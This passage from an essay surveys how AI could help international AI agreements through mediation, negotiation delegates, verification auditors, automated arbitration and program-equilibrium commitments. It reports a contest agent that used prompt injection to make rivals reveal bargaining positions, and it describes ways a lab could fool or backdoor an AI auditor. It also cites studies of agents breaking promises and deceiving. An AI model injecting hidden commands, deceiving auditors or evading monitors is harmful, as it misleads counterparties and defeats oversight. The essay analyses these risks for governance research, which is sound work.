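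Larger groups bring other difficulties. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground within each group, and then combining the groups' statements in stages. Nobody has shown that this works. They also warn that a system rewarded for getting people to endorse its statements might produce short, bland ones when it has to please many people. Governments can already produce bland statements without AI, as the "minimum guardrails" from the November summit suggest.

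*Habermolt* (2026) gives people AI representatives to reduce the time they have to spend reading, writing and returning to a discussion. Ministers and chief executives have little time, so they might need representatives more than most people do. A more basic criticism, which *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe, is that aiming for consensus may conflict with real deliberation. In safety talks, for example, a mediator trained only to win acceptance would tend to drop an inspection clause that both labs dislike, even if the agreement is useless without it.

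### Agents that bargain for people

Delegates have to look after one side's interests, which is a different skill. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent played every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, and over rental and employment contracts in which they could give ground on one issue in return for gains on another.

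Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals, though they got less from each one. The best all-round agent prepared thoroughly before bargaining. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value created and the 93rd for its own share. The agent that was best at claiming value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made rival agents reveal their bargaining positions. A delegate that knew the longest pause a lab could accept would be an obvious target for this.

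All these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the organisers told them exactly what each outcome was worth. A lab considering a six-month delay wouldn't have exact values to give its agent. A high rate of agreement can also reflect caution rather than skill. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models in another bargaining game accepted most offers, and a delegate that did this would reach many agreements but give away a lot.

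In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for real money on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded without asking for approval. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that left an employee with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

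Anthropic also ran trial markets in which each person was randomly assigned a stronger or weaker Claude model to represent them. The stronger model completed about two more deals per person. On average, it sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of a good deal, including in Yang and Nyarko's experiment. A government with the weaker model might sign a lopsided treaty and still feel well represented. For this reason, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' results with what game theory predicts for a capable bargainer in the same position, but no one can calculate that benchmark for a treaty on AI.

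People may not give AI enough control to benefit from its help. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each colour worth different amounts to different players. Players had an AI adviser that suggested moves in one game, a coach that commented on their own ideas in another, and a delegate they could let act for them in a third. Only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. All three used the same model, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its proposals. Still, 44% of the players liked the adviser best, and 19% the delegate.

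Officials who rewrote every offer might lose the gains in the same way. They could keep more of the gains by judging each package as a whole, as in Forethought's procedure, and asking for a new one if they objected. But results from a nine-turn chip game with known values are not a good reason for officials to let a delegate sign for them.

### AI in diplomacy so far

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest test with hostile communities, which involved more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during a war, from April to July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online discussions and then a joint one. Participants submitted statements and voted on each other's. One of the two methods for choosing statements scored each by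 its support in the group that liked it least, so a statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in another scored 40 and lost to one with 70% and 65%. A language model rewrote the chosen statements more clearly, experts reviewed the text, and the participants voted again.

Each final statement, including five addressed to world leaders, had support from at least 84% of the participants on each side. Holding separate discussions and giving each side equal weight would suit talks between countries that distrust each other. But these participants had chosen to work for peace and could not make commitments for any government. The project also had no control group, so nobody knows how well ordinary mediators would have done. The United Nations has run more than 60 online discussions on the same platform since 2020, including one in support of ceasefire talks in Libya.

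Official negotiators have used AI for preparation. Climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn in July 2025 and used AI to organise their priorities and find shared ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). They were trying to align with one another, which is easier than bargaining with a rival. Business Standard describes a tool in Singapore that could draft briefs and speeches and summarise reports on other countries. Gajos and Pan worked with 32 experienced humanitarian negotiators, who did better with tools for exploring a case and its options than with tools that recommended a strategy.

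Researchers at CSIS, a think tank in Washington, tried to find terms for a ceasefire in Ukraine. The radio station WBGO (2025) reported that they trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's negotiating position, then used it to look for areas of agreement. But public positions are a poor guide to what a government would finally accept, because governments state them partly to influence the other side. A similar tool for AI talks could identify Beijing's objection to chip controls, but not what Beijing would concede to have them lifted. Only confidential interviews could provide that information, and neither the US nor China has publicly agreed to give any.

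### When finding terms is the hard part

Carlsmith's doubt about using AI labour for restraint is strongest here, because governments that want an agreement can often find terms without help. In early 1963, talks on a nuclear test ban were stuck on how many inspections each country would allow on its territory. The Americans wanted at least seven a year and the Soviets offered three, so five was an obvious compromise. That July, the two countries and Britain left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections, and completed a treaty in about ten days. The leaders' wish for an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis did more than any search for the right number could have.

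The missing details of the US-China AI incident channel may have a similar explanation. Officials could draft a definition of a serious AI incident in a few days. If the two governments have been silent for two months because they are reluctant to report accidents, using AI to draft faster won't help. AI negotiators probably add little when two governments face one well-understood issue and either prefers no deal.

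AI tools have more to offer when many parties are involved, time is short or information is hard to share. *AI tools for existential security* identifies these conditions. Two parties form one pair with a relationship to manage, six form 15 pairs and thirty form 435, but a mediator working with thirty parties would need only thirty sets of interviews. Each government also has to reconcile its own military, trade and technology officials before it can make an offer. The existing evidence is most relevant to that internal work, because these officials share an employer and at least some aims.

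A neutral tool can help negotiators agree on terms, but it can't ensure that governments accept them. At the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982 and involved more than 150 countries, delegates disagreed about what companies should pay to mine the seabed. They compared proposals using a computer model of a mine's costs and profits, built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model helped them move from a dispute over large advance fees towards payments that rose with a mine's profits. Ronald Reagan then became US president and refused to sign the treaty, mainly because of its rules on seabed mining.

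Time matters most if the required safety tax rises suddenly. With AI delegates, negotiators could prepare for several hundred situations in advance. For example, the terms could set a 20% safety tax if AI does most of a lab's research, and require a joint pause if a model escapes its developer's control. Leaders would still have to approve each set of terms, but they could do this before they knew which lab it would hurt most.

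## Using AI to verify that agreements are kept

A government that agrees to slow AI development will want to know where the other side's AI chips are, what those chips are computing, and whether the safety test results it receives come from the real model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys verification methods based on roughly these questions. It starts with chips because few companies can make them, so inspectors have some chance of following each chip from the factory to a data centre, whereas algorithms and data are much easier to hide.

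*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scheme for verifying work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. A lab or state first declares its data centres and what it ran in them. The verifier then has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, and a sensible one will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the cheat will hide a data centre, and the detection rate for the whole agreement will be about 30%. That is below the roughly 54% that the two-lab deal needed.

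### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance with a whole agreement, and with several in place, the others would compensate if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | A capable state could probably hack today's chips |
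| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | The power that chips draw has to match the work declared | Small violations fit inside the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | A cheat can involve only a few loyal people |
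| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed topics | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other, as they already do | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The chip features, taps and sensors all need more research before they could withstand a determined state. Chips are the hardest case because their makers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by Baker and colleagues' figures.

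Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, and they work best when many people would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. As AI takes over more of the research, a violation will need fewer people, so this protection will probably weaken as AI becomes more dangerous.

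Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, asked what states could verify immediately and after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, for example that a cheat could train a large model across many small data centres and that an agreement might have to cover secret military work. Even so, they found that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, which both a speed limit and a safety tax would require, but they probably could after the five years. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify then.

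These dates apply to verification that protects secrets. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, international inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) Governments in a hurry could therefore verify quite a lot if they let foreign inspectors see more than they would like.

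The dates also assume a serious effort, which didn't exist in early 2025. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading type of verification hardware, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for a broader group. Anthropic's safety compute for one quarter of 2026 probably cost many times as much.

### What an AI auditor would do

None of the six layers depends on AI. Baker and colleagues designed their technical checks as fixed programs, in case neither human nor AI inspectors were available. A fixed program can confirm that a lab stayed under a limit on computing power. It has much more trouble verifying a safety tax, because someone has to decide whether each piece of work counts as safety, and the evidence is in code and plans that no lab would show a rival. This kind of question calls for an AI auditor, a system that inspects one party's confidential data and reports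 only agreed conclusions to another.

Suppose two labs promise that safety work will take at least 20% of their research compute each quarter, which is a safety tax of 25% if the rest goes to capabilities. Lab A's own records show a share of 22%. An AI auditor like the one Forethought has sketched could check Lab A as follows.

The labs first agree on the question, a definition of safety work, and the answers the auditor may give, perhaps only "yes", "no" and "unsure". Lab A then loads its job records, code and research plans onto a computer with no outside connection, where the auditor runs. The auditor compares the records with each other and asks for anything that seems missing, such as the research plan for an expensive job.

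One job labelled "robustness" used 5% of the quarter's compute, but its code seems to train a new programming model. The auditor designs a test that nobody specified in advance. It reruns part of the job and measures what changes. The model gets better at programming but no harder to misuse, so the auditor stops counting the job as safety work, and Lab A's share falls to 17%.

Both labs receive the answer "no" and are told whether the auditor had the access it needed and whether anyone seemed to be trying to distort its conclusions. Lab B learns nothing about the programming model. Lab A's data must then be erased from the auditor's computer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a way to prove that a computer has kept nothing, by filling its memory with random data and then requiring it to return random pieces of that data quickly. A computer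 that had secretly kept other data would not have room for all the random data. This would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives.

A simple fixed test would have added up the labels and passed Lab A at 22%. A better test could look for known kinds of mislabelling, but only those its programmers had foreseen. A human inspector could have followed the same evidence as the AI auditor, but would have learned how Lab A trains programming models, and nobody could erase that knowledge afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting what human inspectors see, or even physically isolating volunteers.

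Human inspectors, like embedded evaluators, are hard to keep. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A lab can't hire away an AI auditor, and a verifier can run as many copies as it can afford.

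### Whether AI auditors are ready

Baker and colleagues thought AI auditors might become feasible because AI agents were quickly getting better at long software and research tasks, but they could not say when the agents would be capable and reliable enough. Capability now looks like a smaller problem than reliability, since the AI systems that found new weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 can presumably follow a training script.

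Reliability is harder to achieve because the auditor faces people who want to fool it, and because its mistakes could start a diplomatic quarrel. An auditor might, for example, wrongly flag one honest job in a thousand. If governments treated every false alarm as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they got used to dismissing alarms, a cheater could claim that a real one was a malfunction. Cankaya thinks the parties need to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm.

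Early versions of the parts needed for AI verification exist. Cankaya describes an inspector agent, built by Hausenloy and Li on Anthropic's Claude, that used readings such as power and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. After each side had inspected the code, they ran it on private data from multiple organisations. This relied on confidential computing, a chip feature that lets a program use data without revealing it to the other participants. Harack thinks the feature is probably good enough for commercial models but would not trust it against a serious American or Chinese attempt to break it. Labs could therefore try out AI auditors on each other well before governments could rely on them.

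### Sealed records and random checks

An auditor also needs to know that the lab hasn't rewritten its records, which can be checked with a cryptographic commitment. The lab runs a file through a public formula that produces a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even a comma in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the hash, so the lab can hand over the hash in January without revealing what the file contains. When the lab produces the file in June, the auditor can run the formula again and see whether the file has changed.

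Cankaya, who works at MIRI, has proposed a system for rival states that combines commitments with random checks:

1. Inspectors attach network taps to the cables that carry data in and out of a group of AI servers.
2. The taps turn the passing data into hashes and send only the hashes to the verifier. The lab keeps the data itself and confirms that the taps sent nothing else.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The lab has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
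4. The lab, the verifier and a third party have each provided one of those computers. All three check that the data matches the hashes, then rerun the AI work that supposedly produced it.
5. Software, including AI inspectors, judges whether the work broke a rule. A result leaves only if the computers agree on it.

If the lab can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its hash, the lab fails the check. If the rerun gives a different result, or the computers' results differ from each other, the parties investigate.

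The design does not require both sides to trust the same chip. They share only simple parts, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light in two, which either side could examine under a microscope.

Random checks keep the cost down because the number needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. If 1% of a lab's work breaks the rules and a check always recognises a violation in the work it examines, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 0.1% of the work breaks the rules, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. The cheating lab in the two-lab model moved about 9% of its budget, and nine checks would catch that more than 54% of the time.

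The auditor's judgment matters more than the number of checks. Suppose the auditor caught only half of the disguised capabilities work it checked. If its misses were random, 17 checks would be enough, instead of nine. But if a particular disguise fooled it every time, a lab that discovered that disguise would use it for all such work, and no number of checks would find any of it.

A lab that fools the verifier may still be caught later, because the verifier can examine stored records again with newer software. However, late detection deters labs less than early detection does, as in the two-lab model.

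Cankaya wants the system to be ready in weeks or months rather than years, and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. These are goals from a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. Training would also be harder to monitor than serving customers. When a lab is serving customers, taps can surround a group of a few hundred chips, but during training far more data moves between chips, so the taps would have to surround a much larger cluster or sample very fast internal connections. This seriously limits the system's use for an agreement on pacing, which would mainly concern the training of new models.

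Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a lab show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it, may eventually replace the sealed computers. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a fairly small language model's work on a single chip. That is far too slow to check everything but might be fast enough to check a few hundred random samples.

### Who inspected whom in past agreements

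Even a reliable auditor is useless if governments won't accept it. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues looked for lessons in an Uppsala University database of 99 verification arrangements from just over 30 arms-control agreements made between 1959 and 2015.

In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 arrangements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In agreements among more than two countries, international bodies carried out the inspections in 47% of cases. They also handled 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, which a country can demand when it suspects another of cheating.

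None of these inspectors was an AI system, and the figures show what governments agreed to, not whether it worked. Still, the figures suggest that the United States and China would each insist on their own auditor rather than share a neutral one. The separate computers in Cankaya's design would allow this. If a treaty had many members, they might accept a single auditor run by an international body, because dozens of national auditors would be hard to coordinate.

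Governments are used to remote monitoring with devices such as cameras and electronic seals. The international bodies in the database used it eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other did. But people interpret what the cameras record. The closest precedent for automating that judgement comes from research on nuclear disarmament. Cankaya describes CIVET, a device that analyses radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. Both sides can study every part of CIVET in advance, which is much harder with an AI system that designs its own tests.

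An AI system could also help when governments are reluctant to accuse each other of breaking an agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that countries have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### How a violator could get around the auditor

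An auditor can only examine what it has access to, so it can't check a hidden data centre. Satellites may miss one that is underground or underwater, and a cheat could also spread its chips over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than search for buildings. AI could help by comparing millions of sales, shipping and electricity records, but tracking would still depend on factories, customs officers and spies. It also gets harder over time, because better algorithms let a cheat do the same work with fewer chips. Baker and colleagues hope to monitor the most advanced systems for long enough to prepare defences, but they don't expect to prevent violations of a given size forever.

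A lab could also fake its data. Commitments don't prevent this, since a lab can commit to a false record, and AI could write months of convincing plans and messages. The best protection is evidence that the lab didn't write, such as data from taps and reruns of the original work. The lab might still hide instructions to the auditor in its files, as one agent did in its messages in the negotiation contest. A lab with a copy of the auditor's model can practise deceiving it until something works. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the system for experts to test while keeping others secret. Harack adds that a lab could train its models to pass the tests if it knew exactly what they were.

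Safety evaluations may also reveal little about how dangerous a model is, even if a hash shows that the tested model is the one the lab uses. MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

Whoever makes the equipment could also hide a flaw in it. Cankaya cites researchers who did this to a chip by altering the chemistry of its silicon but not its layout, so even an electron microscope would have almost no chance of finding the flaw. Nuclear experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

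The auditor's own model may be even harder to trust. Its developer could have trained it to ignore violations whenever a certain phrase appears, and Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an unsolved problem. Using one model from each side helps. If a Chinese model approved everything in a Chinese data centre, its findings would eventually conflict with the American model's, which would lead to an investigation. But a violator could also use such conflicts to leave every finding unresolved.

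A rigged auditor could spy even if it can only answer "yes" or "no". For example, Lab B might secretly program its auditor to raise a false alarm if Lab A uses a particular training method. Lab A could clear its name afterwards, but Lab B would already have learned that Lab A uses the method. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on how many false alarms they will tolerate before they become suspicious, which would limit the leak but not stop it.

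### What AI codebreaking changes

Verification relies heavily on cryptography, and in 2026 AI became much better at breaking it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using one of the company's models had found better attacks on two systems. One was HAWK, a new digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

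In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from the American standards agency NIST. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

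Digital signatures show that a hash came from a tap. A lab that could forge signatures might invent a false history. Cankaya's design limits this danger because the lab and the verifier both store the hashes as they arrive, so a later forgery would not match the verifier's copy. A weakness in the hash function itself would be worse, because the lab could then create an innocent file with the same hash as an incriminating one and hand over the innocent file instead.

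Secrecy about these findings also creates a diplomatic problem. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods, which is sensible while everyone else is still exposed. But Chinese officials would have reason to wonder whether the US government knows of a flaw in any formula it proposes. One answer is to hash every record with two unrelated formulas and let each side choose one. To cheat, someone would then need a single false file that matches the real record's hash under both formulas.

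Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its old cryptography and can test the new methods first. Green made an exception for the case where AI breaks all of the mathematical problems that cryptography depends on. Verification would then have to rely on guards, locked rooms and paper records.

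### Which checks need AI

| Task | What works without AI | What AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and counting chips | Inspections, cameras, sales records and spying, starting now | Faster searches for hidden sites |
| Checking a limit on training compute | Taps, power meters and reruns, after more research | Little that is essential |
| Confirming which model underwent a test | Hashes and secure computers | Almost nothing |
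| Judging whether a model is dangerous | Human experts with deep access | More tests, with less exposure of the model's secrets |
| Searching a model's use for banned purposes | Simple filters and small samples | Judgment about meaning, on a large scale |
| Deciding what counts as safety work | Human inspectors, who learn the lab's secrets | A verdict that doesn't expose those secrets |

Rivals that want an agreement soon should therefore begin with limits on chips and training compute, because they can check those without relying on an AI system's judgment. Such limits would also slow research, while a safety tax alone may not slow it. A government could use human inspectors to enforce a safety tax on its own labs, since it can compel access and punish leaks. The United States and China have no such power over each other, so a safety tax between them probably has to wait for an AI auditor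 that both accept.

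## Using AI to make commitments binding

Verification can catch a government that secretly breaks an agreement, but a government can also openly leave once it no longer benefits. A rival that expects this may refuse to sign, even if both sides would gain from the deal today. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it is most severe when power is shifting quickly, as it may be once AI speeds up AI research.

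### Why a shift in power can ruin a deal

In a simple example, two governments, A and B, are competing for benefits from advanced AI worth 100 in total. If they race, A has a 70% chance of winning everything, and the dangers of racing reduce each side's expected benefit by 15. A can therefore expect 70 − 15 = 55 from a race, and B 30 − 15 = 15. Both would do better to slow down for two years and then split the benefits 70–30.

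But B is building chip factories. By the end of the slowdown, B would have the 70% chance of winning, so it could expect 55 from a race and would no longer settle for 30. That leaves A with at most 45. A foresees this, so it races now. B would gladly promise to keep to the original split, which gives it twice what it expects from an immediate race, but nothing would hold it to the promise.

The deal fails here because power shifts by 40 points, while the two sides would lose only 30 between them by racing. If each government expected to lose 25 by racing, their combined loss would be 50, and they could find terms that would hold after the shift. Agreeing about the risk can therefore also ease the commitment problem.

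B could also compensate A with a payment of at least 10, but it would have to pay early. If B spread the payment evenly over the two years, it could stop paying after six months, when A's chance of winning would have fallen to 60% and A would gain nothing by racing. If 100 stands for $10 trillion, B would have to pay at least $1 trillion in the first six months, probably more than any government has ever paid another.

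### Arbitration with automatic penalties

Instead of paying A, B could leave a deposit with a third party, which B would lose if it races. A deposit of 25 would reduce the value to B of racing at the end of the slowdown from 55 to 30, which equals B's agreed share. But someone has to decide whether B has broken the deal, and a ruling that takes years may come after B has won.

Forethought has sketched an AI arbitrator that could rule much faster. Before anyone signs, the arbitrator reads the agreement and both sides confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arises, it collects documents and logs, interviews each side, considers the case from different viewpoints, and explains its decision. The ruling then automatically releases the deposit or deducts a penalty, with a small extra penalty for submitting evidence that is very likely fraudulent. The loser can pay a small fee for a deeper automated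 review or a larger one for human auditors, and can ultimately go to court.

Mistakes by the arbitrator would make this expensive. If it caught only 80% of violations, B's deposit would have to rise from 25 to about 31. If it also ruled every three months and wrongly ruled against an honest government 2% of the time, that government would have a 15% chance of losing its deposit within two years.

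Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps. But they may lack the judgment for high-stakes cases, they struggle with conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, and nobody can yet show that they are neutral enough. Labs in one country could ask its courts to enforce an arbitrator's ruling. Governments have no comparable court above them, so a ruling would bind them only if the arbitrator controlled something they had already handed over.

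### Programs that read each other

Labs and governments could also make conditional commitments, such as "we will slow down if you do". A commitment can also depend on how dangerous the AI is rather than on what a rival does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a threshold of computing power and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

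If each side waits for the other to slow down first, neither will slow down. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) offers a solution in which each side lets a computer program make its decision, and each program can read the other.

The starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Two governments each choose once, at the same time, whether to slow down or race. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both slow down and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.

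Each government could instead submit a program. One such program, called Match here, slows down if the other program's text is identical to its own and races otherwise. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B submits Match | B submits "always race" | B submits "always slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A submits Match | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| A submits "always race" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| A submits "always slow" | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

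If B submits Match, A gets 2 by also submitting Match and at most 0 by submitting anything else. The same is true for B, so neither has a reason to switch. Cooperation becomes stable because changing one government's program changes what the other's program does, so a government can no longer race while the other slows down.

Match makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a pair of "always race" programs is also stable. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that programs can stabilise any outcome, including very lopsided deals, that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff.

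The result assumes that the players agree on a programming language, that a shared computer runs both programs, and that each program always reaches a decision. It also assumes that nobody swaps a program after the other side has read it and the players do what their programs decide. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such schemes work poorly when someone can't fully inspect the code or can modify it after inspection. For governments, this problem is harder than writing the program.

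### Cooperation by proof

Match is also fragile, because one extra space in either program's text would make both sides race. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if their texts differ, and neither cooperates with a program that defects.

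Each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this apparent circularity. It holds that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both programs slow down". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and slow down, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists, and the programs will find it if they can search for long enough.

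Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used computer-checked proofs to study how programs like these interact. Programs that assume cooperation by default do badly. Suppose one program slows down unless it can prove that the other will race, and the other races unless it can prove that the first will slow down. The first program slows down and the second races. Even two copies of the first program both race, because Löb's argument also applies to the statement "both programs race". A lab or government writing a conditional promise should therefore require evidence of cooperation, rather than assume cooperation until it has evidence of a breach.

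Programs may be able to cooperate without being fully transparent to each other. Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs that had only partial information about which of eight programs they faced. When programs had to be 80% confident that they faced one they would cooperate with, full cooperation was impossible if the information removed 47% of their uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be certain, full cooperation required full transparency.

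These thresholds apply to a small set of short programs. Whether a large language model keeps a promise depends on billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand, not on any line of code. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into models' internal workings will help to improve this understanding.

### What language models do in these games

Language models can at least read short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models read 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced class names that hinted at the strategy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of each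 other's policies. An approximate reading is weaker than a proof, and a government relying on one would have to decide how many wrong predictions it could tolerate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs that could read their opponents' code, but this did not reliably lead to cooperation. They told some agents to cooperate, some to deceive, and some to maximise their score, then used the scores to simulate which kinds of agent would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins, the score-maximisers displaced both.

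Unenforced promises are even less dependable. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put groups of five AI agents into games where they planned privately, announced what they would do, and then acted. Across three models and six games, agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their promises. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in one game and broke 62% in another. Some broken promises were harmless, as when agents said they would order an expensive meal but chose a cheap one, which lowered the shared bill. Still, an AI delegate that keeps its promises in tests may break them in a negotiation with different incentives.

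*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and found that binding arrangements worked much better. The first column of figures below shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The second shows the result of a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | Share of possible gain | After successful models spread |
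|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% | 100% |

The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them. But the experimenters guaranteed that the winning contract or mediator would work as written, and governments have no such guarantee.

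How a contract is written and enforced also affects whether it helps. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents crossing a board on which each needed the other's coloured chips. When neither could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with one that software enforced automatically. With a contract in ordinary language, which an AI judge interpreted at each turn, both finished 46% of the time. This seems to be mainly because agents relied too much on the ordinary-language contracts and made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, rather than because of the judge.

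On boards where one player could finish alone, the software-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A country that is ahead in AI might likewise see little reason to sign. All these experiments used models released between 2024 and early 2026, and newer models may negotiate better contracts.

### AI systems that enforce a treaty

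*AI tools for existential security* suggests that governments could go further and give AI systems the power to enforce some parts of a treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a limited version, in which a state's AI agents follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If AI did most of the research, a government that decided to race would be delayed, because its own agents would refuse to help and it would have to retrain them or build others.

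Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that much more durable enforcement is possible. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument has three steps:

1. Digital error correction and copies in many places could preserve an institution's goals, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction, almost perfectly. An institution could even preserve the AI minds that interpret those goals.
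2. The institution could prevent its AI systems from drifting away from the goals. It could restart an original copy to judge difficult cases, or take a majority vote among copies with different experiences. If five copies each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers created such an institution and let it defend itself, it could stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. It might then pursue its goals for millions of years.

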